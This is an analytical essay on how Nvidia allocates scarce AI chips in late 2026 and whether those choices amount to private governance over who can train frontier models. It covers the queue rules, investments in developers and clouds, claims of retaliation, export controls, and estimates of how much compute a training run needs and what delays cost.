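# Chip Allocation as Private Governance: Nvidia's Influence over Who Can Build Frontier AI

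## What is chip allocation, and why might it count as governance?

Chip allocation is how a seller of AI chips decides, when customers order more than it can deliver, which of them to supply, with how many chips, and when. The dominant seller is Nvidia, an American company. In its results of 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Customers wanted to buy more than that, so Nvidia could not fill every order. Nobody can train a leading AI model without a great many of these chips, so choosing which orders to fill gives Nvidia some say in who can build one. Its sales decisions might therefore count as a form of governance.

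The chips in question are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's accelerators are called GPUs (graphics processing units) because engineers first designed this type of chip to draw images on screens. Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU.

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output fits the data. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model, and researchers measure training compute in total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Frontier developers are organisations that train models at or near the highest current capability, using thousands of AI chips or more working together. The compute in a training run is roughly the number of chips, multiplied by the speed they achieve in practice and the time they run. A developer that receives half the chips it ordered can run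 them for twice as long, train with less compute, or look for chips elsewhere.

### The shortage in late 2026

In August 2026 Nvidia gave investors its first revenue forecast for the whole of the following fiscal year (Gerut 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). It expected revenue to grow by about 70% in the year ending January 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *Nvidia caps its own growth at 70%*, read this as a supply limit, the most that Nvidia could secure from its suppliers. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, told analysts that customers' own forecasts pointed to a doubling.

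Martin (2026), in *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania*, put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. Analysts expected revenue of about $411 billion in the current fiscal year, and the difference between 70% and 100% growth on that base is about $123 billion. This figure includes other kinds of chip as well as accelerators, and because it is in dollars, rising prices increase it.

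Nvidia raised the forecast to 75% in November, according to Wheatley's *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (2026). On 1 December, Kress told an investor conference that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist* (2026) reports that Kress expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least fiscal 2028. Some firms that resell Nvidia's systems told Martin about waits of up to a year, and a director at one large reseller wondered how to explain to a business customer that the hardware might be eight to twelve months away.

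There are reasons to discount the doubling, though. The forecast comes from a seller and relies on what its customers say they will want, and customers who expect to receive less than they order have good reason to ask for more than they need. Gerut presents the forecast as Nvidia's answer to critics who see a bubble in AI spending and who complain of "circular financing", in which a supplier funds the customers who then buy from it. The Information's *Unpacking the Mystery of Getting Chip Allocation From Nvidia* refers to growing questions about a glut. In September 2026, some of the industry's best-known figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, called for AI development to slow down, though the hardware analysts Martin consulted saw no effect on orders.

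The shortage is real as of December 2026, but its size and end date are much less certain. The shortage matters because in a glut, a customer Nvidia turned away could buy the same chips from someone who had too many, and Nvidia's choice of customers would matter much less.

### From the factory to the developer

Nvidia designs accelerators, but other companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates the chips, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron supply the memory, and other companies package and test the result. A problem at any of these suppliers can delay every later step, and memory is the worst bottleneck Nvidia cites.

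Nvidia has responded by paying early. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals with six suppliers that reserve capacity at nearly every stage of production through 2028. EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's supply commitments stood at $390 billion by late October 2026. Rival chip designers cannot use the capacity Nvidia has reserved, so these deals may shorten the wait for Nvidia's chips and lengthen it for alternatives. The effect is smaller than it first appears because part of the money pays for new production lines.

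Next, Nvidia decides which buyers to supply. This is vendor allocation in the strict sense. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) maps the routes a chip can then take. Some end customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy finished servers from builders such as Super Micro, Dell or Lenovo. The rest buy through a few large distributors, which supply resellers, many of them small and scattered across the world.

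Every firm along these routes can decline an order or put it at the back of its queue. Delivery times also depend on how much stock a firm keeps. The sales chief of one Nvidia partner told Martin that Dell or MSI would quote 12 to 16 weeks for a system, while Supermicro could ship certain models in about two because it had stocked them at its own risk.

Many developers rent all their chips from cloud providers, companies that own accelerators and sell access to them. The largest providers, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers, and the newer specialists are called neoclouds. A cloud provider is the last company in the supply chain that can turn a developer away. Hyperscalers also train their own models, so they may want the chips for themselves.

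Some of these refusals matter more than others. A customer turned down by one reseller can try another. But Nvidia supplies all the resellers, so if it refused a customer and the refusal held across every sales channel, the customer would be left with second-hand chips or chips designed by another company.

But Nvidia's control over a chip weakens each time the chip changes hands. Avellar and Grunewald explain that US law does not hold Nvidia or a server builder responsible for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless the company had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. The company must ask questions when there are warning signs, and it may not deliberately avoid finding out. They think it is not feasible to track every chip through so many hands. Nvidia therefore has much more control over who first receives its chips than over who ends up using them.

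### Price, discretion and government order

The textbook way to distribute a scarce good is to raise its price until demand matches supply. Martin found that prices for AI systems were rising fast and that resellers expected increases from Nvidia itself. But if price alone were balancing supply and demand, there would be no $100 billion gap between what customers want at current prices and what they will get. Nvidia reported a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of the goods, of 75.0% in the summer quarter and 74.8% in the autumn quarter. A seller raising prices as far as the shortage allowed would probably show a rising margin. Nvidia seems more like a company that passes on its higher costs and leaves some demand unmet.

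When customers have to queue for chips, the vendor has discretion over the order in which they are served. Nvidia has a stated policy for deciding that order. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has also always watched closely how the company allocates chips among its cloud customers, according to The Information. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and later that month Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated him.

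The remaining way is by government order, which for AI chips mainly means export controls, the rules on which goods may go to which countries, users and uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them. Where the rules require a licence, the seller must apply before shipping, and BIS may approve, attach conditions or refuse. Shipping without a required licence is illegal. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of May 2026 confirmed that suppliers need a licence to sell to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries such as China, even when the chips go to subsidiaries elsewhere. In November 2026, BIS also required licences for chips bound for data centres abroad that would provide such companies with substantial computing capacity, according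 to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The same rule extended licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Secretary saw an increased risk that buyers would pass the chips on, as Johnson (2026) explains in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Most of these controls prohibit sellers from sending chips to certain places and leave other decisions to the seller. But BIS has twice come close to allocating chips itself. A January 2025 rule set a quota of chips for many countries. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, BIS would presume in favour of granting licences until exports to a country reached its quota, and would refuse them afterwards. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the new requirements.

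A January 2026 rule made it possible to sell certain chips to China, on terms that put American buyers first. According to the law firm Finnegan's summary, the seller must certify that supply in the United States is adequate. The text in the Federal Register also limits total shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to customers for use in the United States, so 100,000 chips shipped for American use would permit at most 50,000 to China and Macau. The rule does not set an order of priority among American customers, so Nvidia still decides which American developers to supply first.

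A vendor can also refuse a customer on its own initiative. In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation in the US, on an internal "no sell" list, EconoTimes reported. For the customer, being on the list has much the same effect as being refused a licence, at least for new chips from Nvidia. But the list is an internal business decision, whereas BIS acts under a statute and publishes its rules, even when it skips the usual round of public comment, as it did in November.

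### When a sales decision becomes a rule for others

In private governance, a company or other private body, rather than a state, sets and enforces rules for others. Chip companies could plausibly do this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) includes decision-makers at AI companies among the "policymakers" who can use compute to steer AI. But every seller chooses its customers to some extent, and that alone doesn't make it a governing body. Vendor allocation would count as private governance only if three things were true.

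For allocation to count as governance, the vendor must have discretion. If Nvidia filled orders by date, or if contracts and export rules settled every delivery in advance, it would have little left to decide.

To count as governance, the choice must also change what other people can do. Timing alone may be enough, because Nvidia releases new designs about once a year. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, gives the sequence as Vera Rubin now, Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028. If a developer waits twelve months for its order, its competitors may have moved on to the next generation by then. Whether such a delay determines who can train a frontier model or is only an inconvenience is an empirical question.

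Those affected must also be unable to go elsewhere easily. A restaurant that turns away a party without a booking uses its discretion and affects their evening, but they can eat next door. A developer's alternatives might be another company's accelerators or a cloud provider with spare capacity. This is probably the condition that most of the argument depends on, and the first that would fail in a glut of chips.

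Even if all of that holds, making rules on purpose is different from having power as a by-product of ordinary selling. If Nvidia announced that it would supply only developers who met some standard of conduct, it would be openly making a rule. The "no sell" list is a small step in that direction. But if Nvidia merely preferred customers who order early and in bulk, because they are less trouble, small developers would still be short of chips, even if nobody at the company had any view about who ought to build advanced AI.

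One can argue that a vendor's influence over who gets chips counts as governance only when it is deliberate. People can know, obey and dispute a rule, and if side effects also counted, every large supplier would govern and the word would stop being useful. But a developer without chips is no better off when the vendor didn't intend that result. A workable test is whether customers change their plans to stay in the vendor's favor. If they do, the vendor's habits are working as rules, written or not; otherwise, "market power" is the better term.

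Nvidia's power over allocation can be legitimate, since someone has to decide who gets chips first and a company may do it well. The concern is whether Nvidia is accountable, meaning that it has to meet known standards, give reasons for its decisions and face consequences if it breaks those standards. The question is whether Nvidia's choices about whom to supply give it unaccountable control over who can train the most capable AI models and, to the extent that they do, who else could make those choices.

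## How does Nvidia decide who gets its chips, and what does it stand to gain?

Outsiders know about Nvidia's allocation policy mostly from Huang's answers to questions. He gave the best-known answer on a quarterly earnings call in February 2024, when Matt Ramsay, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, asked how Nvidia divided its chips among competing customers, and between industries and small start-ups. According to Insider Monkey's *NVIDIA Corporation (NASDAQ:NVDA) Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, Huang replied, "We allocate fairly," and added that the company tried "to avoid allocating unnecessarily".

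Huang used "unnecessary allocation" to mean sending chips to a customer whose data centre was not ready, so that they would sit idle. He did not say what he meant by fairness. He also described a commercial aim. Nvidia works directly with many of the companies that rent computing power, so it can get what he called a "twofer" by allocating chips to a cloud provider and bringing it a customer at the same time. Kress, who answered first, said it helped with allocation that Nvidia had worked with many of these customers for years and that they discussed their future needs with the company well before buying. A new developer does not have this history with Nvidia.

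Nvidia has a selfish reason to be fair, or at least to look fair. Robison (2024), in *Customer demand for Nvidia chips is so far above supply*, points out that customers who suspect favouritism may order more than they need, or turn to AMD, its main rival in GPU design. Inflated orders would make Nvidia's planning harder and could leave it with unsold stock if customers later cancelled.

In September 2024, Huang told a Goldman Sachs conference that delivery was "really emotional" for customers because it directly affected their revenues and competitiveness, and that the situation was "really tense". Fortune (2024) noted that four data-centre customers had supplied nearly half of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter. With so few large buyers, a decision about one customer can shift a noticeable part of the world's supply.

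### The queue as Huang describes it

In July 2025, Huang explained how to get an allocation: "Place a PO. That's it." A PO, or purchase order, is a customer's formal commitment to buy. Benzinga reported that Nvidia had also begun showing partners its product plans a year ahead so they could order in time.

He gave a much fuller account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an April 2026 interview, *Jensen Huang*. Nvidia first works out a forecast with each customer, because chips and data centres take a long time to build. The customer then has to place an order, as talks alone are not enough. After that, Nvidia serves orders first in, first out. But if a customer's data centre isn't ready, or other components are missing, Nvidia may serve somebody else first. Huang described this as a way to keep his own factory's output moving.

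Patel asked whether the highest bidder could jump the queue. "We never do that," Huang said. He called it bad business practice and said he would rather be dependable, so Nvidia keeps to the price it quotes even if demand "goes through the roof". Resellers reported rising prices in 2026, which is consistent with this if Nvidia honours old quotes and charges more for new orders. The increases are harder to reconcile with his claim that Nvidia, unlike others in the chip industry, doesn't change its prices when demand is higher.

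Liang's *Nvidia says GPU allocation follows first-come, first-served principle, not highest bidder* reported the policy in those terms, but Huang's account contains more discretion than "first-come, first-served" suggests. Much can depend on the details. Suppose Nvidia can ship 100,000 chips in a quarter. Customer A ordered 90,000 in January, customer B ordered 20,000 in February and customer C ordered 10,000 in March.

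| Rule | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order date alone | 90,000 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Same proportion of every order | 75,000 | 16,667 | 8,333 |
| Order date, but A has room for only 70,000 | 70,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

Either of the first two rules could seem fair. Huang's rule is closest to the last, under which C's whole delivery depends on whether Nvidia judges A's building to be ready. If it does, C gets nothing this quarter. Huang did not say what evidence that judgement requires or whether a customer can contest it.

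A strict first-come, first-served rule would also favour some customers. Those with a lot of capital can order early and in bulk, and those who know the product plans best can time their orders well. Huang told Patel that Nvidia would happily take an order for a single rack of servers or for $100 billion of equipment. By that account, a small buyer can join the queue, but it is unclear how long it would wait behind a $100 billion order.

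Many developers never join this queue because they rent chips from cloud companies. Patel said the five largest cloud companies account for 60% of Nvidia's revenue. Huang answered that most of the chips they buy serve outside customers. If so, a developer's wait often depends on a second queue, which Amazon or Microsoft runs under its own rules.

Nvidia also rations engineering help. Huang said the number of engineers it has assigned to AI laboratories is "insane", and that they often make a laboratory's software run twice as fast. If arithmetic is the bottleneck, doubling the speed of 50,000 chips is worth about as much as adding 50,000 more. Nvidia doesn't allocate this help by order date or purchase order, so a developer could receive its chips on time and still be at a disadvantage.

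Nvidia acknowledges using forecasts, order dates and readiness as criteria. Other claimed criteria come only from press reports or industry talk. Patel raised one with Huang, saying that Nvidia is known for spreading scarce chips among neoclouds such as CoreWeave, Crusoe and Lambda to make sure they survive. Huang rejected the premise. Two more serious claims are that Nvidia approves the customers of cloud providers and that it punishes buyers who talk to its rivals.

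### How much depended on Huang

The Information reported that Huang kept a close watch over allocation, which fits with other details. In April 2024 he hand-delivered the first server built on the new H200 chip to OpenAI. The next year, after Nvidia wrote off $5 billion worth of an older generation of chips, he invited anyone who wanted extras to "just give me a call".

In 2024, Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, said publicly that he and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, had begged Huang for GPUs at a dinner. Huang told Patel that the dinner took place and was wonderful, but that nobody begged. They "just had to place an order". It is hard to learn much from the story either way, because large customers in every industry have dinner with the heads of their suppliers. It would matter more whether an order moved up the queue afterwards.

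Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned eleven days later, too short an absence to show how far the system could run without him. Chips take months to make, and customers had ordered the November deliveries long before. Nvidia made Kress interim chief executive while she remained chief financial officer, and appointed Harvey Jones, a former head of the chip-design software company Synopsys, as its board's first chair. Jones said he expected customer commitments to continue without interruption. Kress was already familiar with the system, having answered questions about "our allocation process" since at least 2024.

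Some changes outlasted the episode. Jones stayed on as chair. Nvidia announced that a new committee of independent directors would oversee trade compliance and national security risks, and that it would hire a chief compliance officer. In the announcement, Nvidia gave neither the committee nor the officer any task concerning how it divides chips among lawful customers. The officer might look into that if it raised competition law issues, but export controls were plainly the main concern.

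The US government had some part in Huang's return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that the board took advice from senior officials before it voted, and that President Trump had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement the day before. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia told its suppliers to halt all server shipments for export checks, according to Nikkei Asia, as cited in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reportedly Halts All Server Shipments for Export Compliance Re-Checks*. A halt like that delays every customer, whatever its place in the queue.

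### Stakes in the developers

Nvidia owns stakes in companies that compete for its chips. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, it invested $17.5 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, mostly to support AI developers and early-stage start-ups, according to Game Industry Library's summary of its annual report.

In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced the largest of these deals, a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI built new data centres. A smaller investment later replaced it. In April 2026 Patel cited reports that Nvidia was investing up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic. Huang spoke of an OpenAI investment on a "$30 billion scale" and said he was "delighted" to be an investor in Anthropic. His remarks show that both investments went ahead, but they don't establish that Nvidia has paid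 the full amounts.

Nvidia invests in developers partly to keep them on its chips, and a developer that takes the money probably understands this. Huang was frank about this purpose. Google and Amazon had invested heavily in Anthropic early on, and in return Anthropic used their computing power. Nvidia was not ready to do the same at the time, and Huang wrongly assumed that such a developer could raise the money from venture capitalists. He considers this his mistake and says he won't repeat it. Patel noted that Anthropic had just announced another very large order for Google's TPUs.

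Owning a stake in some AI developers could tempt Nvidia to favour them. Huang says that he goes out of his way not to pick winners and that when he invests in one developer of AI models, he invests in all of them. He recalls that Nvidia began as one of 60 companies making 3D graphics chips, with a design so wrong that everyone would have counted it out. Nvidia would gain little by favouring one developer if it held similar stakes in every serious one, but $30 billion and $10 billion are not similar stakes, and some developers will always be too new for Nvidia to have invested in them.

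Owning part of a customer gives Nvidia a small financial incentive to supply that customer first. At a gross margin of about 75%, $1 billion worth of chips brings Nvidia about $750 million whichever customer buys them. If Nvidia owns 3% of one customer, and early delivery raises that customer's value by $1 billion, Nvidia's share of the gain is $30 million. That wouldn't justify losing a sale, but in a shortage Nvidia doesn't lose one. It can supply the customer it partly owns first and the other one later, and still collect the full margin on both. Even a small incentive can then decide who gets chips first, unless Nvidia has a reason not to favor that customer. The main such reason is its reputation.

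### Money for the clouds

Nvidia's support for neoclouds gives it more influence than its shares in developers do. Huang told Patel that CoreWeave would not exist without Nvidia's help, and that two others, Nscale and Nebius, would not be where they are. Patel cited reports that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in CoreWeave and provided a backstop of up to $6.3 billion, which is a promise to buy computing capacity if other customers don't. The backstop costs Nvidia nothing if CoreWeave finds enough customers, and it lets CoreWeave build with much less risk.

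Patel asked how Nvidia could claim both that it doesn't prop up neoclouds and that neoclouds wouldn't exist without it. Huang answered that they come to Nvidia, and that they need a business plan, expertise and passion before it will help. That is a reasonable way to invest, but it also means Nvidia picks winners, because someone there reads the business plans and turns some of them down.

In July 2026 Nvidia went further and began supporting the credit of smaller clouds, such as Sharon AI and Firmus, and taking a long-term share of what they earn from its GPUs (Sweezy, 2026, *NVIDIA Disrupts Tech Supply Chain With New GPU Revenue Sharing Model*). It also promised to rent capacity in newly built data centres and guaranteed their owners a minimum revenue. By late August it had committed $36 billion in this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative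 after reported partner backlash*.

The Wall Street Journal reported that, as a condition of the guarantees, Nvidia told some of these clouds they could lease the GPUs only to customers it approved. According to the newspaper, Nvidia then put some of the deals on hold because partners resented the interference and people inside the company feared antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia denied the pause. Its spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that the business model was "still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand", which neither confirms nor denies that Nvidia required approval of the clouds' customers.

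If the report is right, this is the clearest known case of Nvidia deciding who may use its chips after it has sold them. Cloud providers ordinarily choose their own tenants, but an approval clause would give Nvidia that choice, at least at the clouds that take its guarantees. Downing (2026) reports in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* that Nvidia has also limited how much Chinese business its overseas cloud partners may take on.

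Such a clause has an ordinary commercial purpose, because Nvidia pays if the data centre stands empty and so needs tenants who can pay their rent. A bank that had guaranteed the same revenue might ask for something similar, but unlike Nvidia it wouldn't sell the chips, own shares in some of the would-be tenants or train models itself. The list of approved customers, and the grounds for leaving anyone off it, would show whether Nvidia was screening for ability to pay or for something else.

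Nvidia's investments also affect which customers are ready to receive chips. In August 2026 it bought a minority stake in Cloverleaf Infrastructure, its third investment in quick succession in companies that secure land and electricity for data centres. The Information's *Nvidia is Using Land and Electricity Deals* describes this as a race to lock up capacity for Nvidia's hardware before its rivals can. A cloud provider that builds on one of these sites, with a guarantee from Nvidia to show its lenders, will tend to be ready sooner than one that has to find its own land, power and credit. So although readiness is probably a neutral test in many cases, Nvidia could apply it honestly and still deliver first to the customers it had financed.

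In November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* gave a larger figure. Most of that is presumably money Nvidia has promised to its own suppliers, though "guarantees" may suggest help for customers. The rest of the headline describes a jump in supply commitments, which alone stood at $390 billion in late October.

### Complaints of retaliation

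The harshest accusation is that Nvidia delays the orders of customers who deal with its competitors. In early 2024 Jonathan Ross, then chief executive of the AI chip start-up Groq, told the Wall Street Journal that buyers feared this. Scott Herkelman, a former AMD executive, wrote on social media that it happened more often than people would expect. Nvidia's general reply is that it allocates fairly. When news of an American competition inquiry came out later that year, the company said that it won on merit and that customers could choose whatever suited them best.

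Neither man was a neutral witness. Ross was selling a rival product, and a story about frightened customers helped explain why more of them had not bought it. He was also reporting other people's fears, which may have been sincere but mistaken. Herkelman made the stronger claim but named no customer or order. But a customer with a grievance would have good reason to keep quiet while it still needed chips, so the lack of named victims is only weak evidence in Nvidia's favour.

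Groq is no longer an independent critic, because Nvidia licensed its technology and hired Ross in December 2025. Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing* (2026) calls the deal an acquisition.

The largest customers don't seem to suffer for dealing with rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design their own accelerators and still buy from Nvidia in huge quantities. OpenAI has signed a deal with AMD and is developing its own chip, and Nvidia invested in it anyway. Huang told Patel that he was "not offended" by customers who tried something else, since otherwise they wouldn't know how good Nvidia's products were. But these are the customers Nvidia has the most to lose by angering. It has much less to lose with a neocloud that has one data centre and a bank loan, so retaliation, if it happens at all, is more likely against a company like that.

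Retaliation would also cost Nvidia little during a shortage, because it could sell a disloyal customer's chips to someone else and earn the same money that quarter. The customer might not be able to tell that the delay was deliberate, since a delay caused by a real shortage would look the same from outside. Even if Nvidia never retaliates, a buyer who believes the rumour may decide not to test AMD's chips this year.

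There is some political evidence that customers change their plans to stay in Nvidia's favour. *How Nvidia Uses Its Soft Power to Influence Customers and Shape Policy*, published by The Information, reports that in autumn 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, posted a news story about the company's changing stance on selling advanced chips to China and asked colleagues, "What is our policy on chip exports?" Nvidia wants to sell to China, and OpenAI depends on Nvidia for chips and money. OpenAI could have changed its position for other reasons, and a change after Nvidia invested does not show that Nvidia asked for it. Still, if a developer of OpenAI's size considers its supplier's wishes on national policy, smaller ones probably do too.

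### Unsold servers

All of this assumes a shortage, which showed signs of easing in late November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported "a sudden overhang of supply" that had built up within weeks. The Information's *AI Stocks’ Big Worry* described investors' fear of a glut in a week when Nvidia's shares fell nearly 6% in one day, erasing the gains from Huang's return.

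Even so, Kress could have been right when she said a few days later that demand still exceeded supply. Customers may be waiting for the newest chips while older or badly placed servers go unsold. Some of the excess may also come from the new limits on Chinese business, which would leave overseas cloud companies with machines they had meant to rent to Chinese firms.

A lasting glut would make retaliation expensive for Nvidia, because every chip it withheld would be a lost sale. It would also make Nvidia's guarantees more valuable. A neocloud with empty data centres needs guaranteed minimum revenue far more than early delivery, and if the reports about approved tenants are right, that guarantee comes with conditions. Nvidia's influence might then come less from selling scarce chips and more from providing credit. Nvidia would also take on more financial risk, since it would have to pay for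 capacity that nobody else wanted.

### Nvidia as its own customer

Nvidia trains its own AI models, mainly a family called Nemotron. Every chip it keeps for this work is one that an outside developer can't buy. If Nvidia put itself first, its researchers ought to have plenty of chips.

Nvidia apparently doesn't favor itself in the simplest way, by supplying its own researchers first. Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research at Nvidia, told Fortune (2026) in April that GPUs were scarce even for his own teams. This makes financial sense, because a GPU sells for over $30,000 and Nvidia gives up that sale when it keeps one for its own laboratory.

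It isn't strong evidence, however, because researchers nearly always want more computing power than they have. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has called dividing up GPUs there "pain and suffering", even though OpenAI has many of them. Catanzaro's teams could be short of chips and still have more than most independent developers. To judge this, one would need to know how many chips Nvidia keeps, what share of its output that is, and whether the share rises when outside customers are waiting. The capacity that Nvidia has promised to rent from cloud providers should count as well, because Nvidia could use it for Nemotron without appearing to hold back chips.

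### Telling a queue from favouritism

The evidence so far suggests that ordinary business reasons explain most of what outsiders can see of Nvidia's allocation. Big customers get more chips because they order more, order earlier, and can usually install and power them. Retaliation is still only alleged, but favouritism through financing is partly on record, since Huang says openly that some neoclouds owe their existence to Nvidia.

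Nvidia's records could settle much of this. The most useful would be a log of every large order, showing its date and size, the promised delivery date, the actual shipping date and the reason for any change. The log would also need to show when Nvidia judged a customer's data centre unready, and on what evidence, because a judgment recorded before a delay is much more convincing than one that first appears after the customer complains. Investigators would also need to know which customers Nvidia had invested in or guaranteed, and when it learned that a customer was talking to a rival.

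Investigators could use those records to compare customers who ordered similar quantities at about the same time. If those who also bought from AMD waited longer, that would suggest Nvidia was punishing them, but it would not prove it. Some customers turn to AMD because Nvidia has already kept them waiting. Investigators would have to check whether the promised delivery date slipped before or after Nvidia learned about the AMD purchase.

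Comparing the customers that Nvidia finances with the rest is harder. If Nvidia's money is what made some of their data centres ready, comparing only customers who were equally ready would remove the advantage the comparison is supposed to measure. It would be better to run the comparison twice, with and without adjusting for readiness. The first would test whether Nvidia moves customers it finances up the queue, and the second would show how far ahead they end up, whether or not it does.

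Even this might fail for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and each order is unusual. Internal messages would then be better evidence than statistics, especially messages in which someone moved a delivery date and gave the reason.

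## Could a refusal or a delay stop a developer from training a frontier model?

If Nvidia refused a developer's order or filled it several months late, the harm would depend on how many chips the developer needs, how far it falls behind while it waits, and where else it can get computing power.

### How many chips a training run takes

A short formula gives the number of chips, N, that a training run needs:

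N = C / (p × u × T)

Here C is the total number of operations in the run, p is each chip's peak number of operations per second, u is the share of that peak the chips reach in practice, and T is the training time in seconds.

A developer would need about 32,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, to finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 90 days. With half as many, the same run would take 180 days. Each H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips spend a lot of their time waiting for data from memory and from each other, so 40% of the peak is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, each chip performs about 3.1 × 10^21 operations over 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds.

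Runs of this size can produce frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that these include models that set performance records. The count covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

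The exceptions to "most" may include the strongest models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10^26 operations, and guesses that Anthropic's next, larger run will take about 1.5 × 10^27. With the same type of chip and the same 90 days, those runs would need about 96,000 and 480,000 chips. Other developers may also need more chips than Anthropic to get the same result. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, believes the company trains more efficiently than its peers.

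Even so, 32,000 chips is a small part of the market. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares different makes of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's working stock at about 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The example run would occupy 0.2% of that. According to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, Nvidia alone shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or about 32,000 a day.

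A developer that Nvidia refused would have to find only a very small share of the world's chips elsewhere. But those chips would need to be close together and connected by fast links, so the developer couldn't buy a few hundred in one place and a few hundred in another.

### The chips a developer needs besides

The final training run uses only a small share of a frontier developer's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving its users. The example run would use less than 2% of them for three months.

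The comparison is similar for spending. Assuming a chip rents for $3 an hour, 32,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $210 million. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill was almost $10 billion from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

Much of the rest goes to experiments. Researchers try new methods on smaller models, and many fail. *My picture of the present in AI* treats compute for experiments as one input to algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. It attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall AI progress to such methods. A developer with just enough chips for its final run would have to rely on methods that others had tested.

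Developers also need chips to serve users, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* summarises a May 2026 finding by the organisation's researchers that demand for AI output seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. A developer short of chips can cut its experiments, which hurts its next model, or turn away paying customers, which leaves it less money for its next chip order. Nvidia could therefore set a developer back by refusing or delaying an order, even if the developer still had enough chips for its final training run.

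A refusal or delay may matter more as AI systems take over research. According to IT之家, McCandlish expects progress to speed up as these systems do more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, but he still regards compute as an important foundation of AI research. The systems doing the research run on chips, so a developer without enough chips would be able to run fewer of these systems.

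### What a delay costs

A delay sets a developer back less than it appears to, because methods improve in the meantime. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. Its central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given point on the scale was falling by a factor of about six per year.

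A sixfold yearly gain is a factor of 6^(3/12), or 1.57, over three months. A developer that starts three months late therefore needs 1/1.57, or 64%, of the original compute for the same result. The table applies this to the 90-day run, assuming that the developer eventually receives all the chips it ordered.

| Chips arrive late by | Compute for the same result | Length of the run | Model finished late by |
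|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 64% | 58 days | about 2 months |
| 6 months | 41% | 37 days | about 4 months |
| 12 months | 17% | 15 days | about 9½ months |

But the same result is worth less by then, because competitors also have the better methods and have kept adding chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year through 2025. A competitor growing at that rate would have 41% more computing power after three months. The late developer can use its full 90 days to train a better model than it first planned, but the leaders will be training an even better one.

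If nobody sold a developer any new chips for a year, it would lose about five to six months of progress relative to the frontier. Ho and colleagues find that frontier models gained about 0.55 units of capability per year, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better methods alone, with no increase in compute, would have added about 0.3 units, or about 0.25 units less than the frontier gained.

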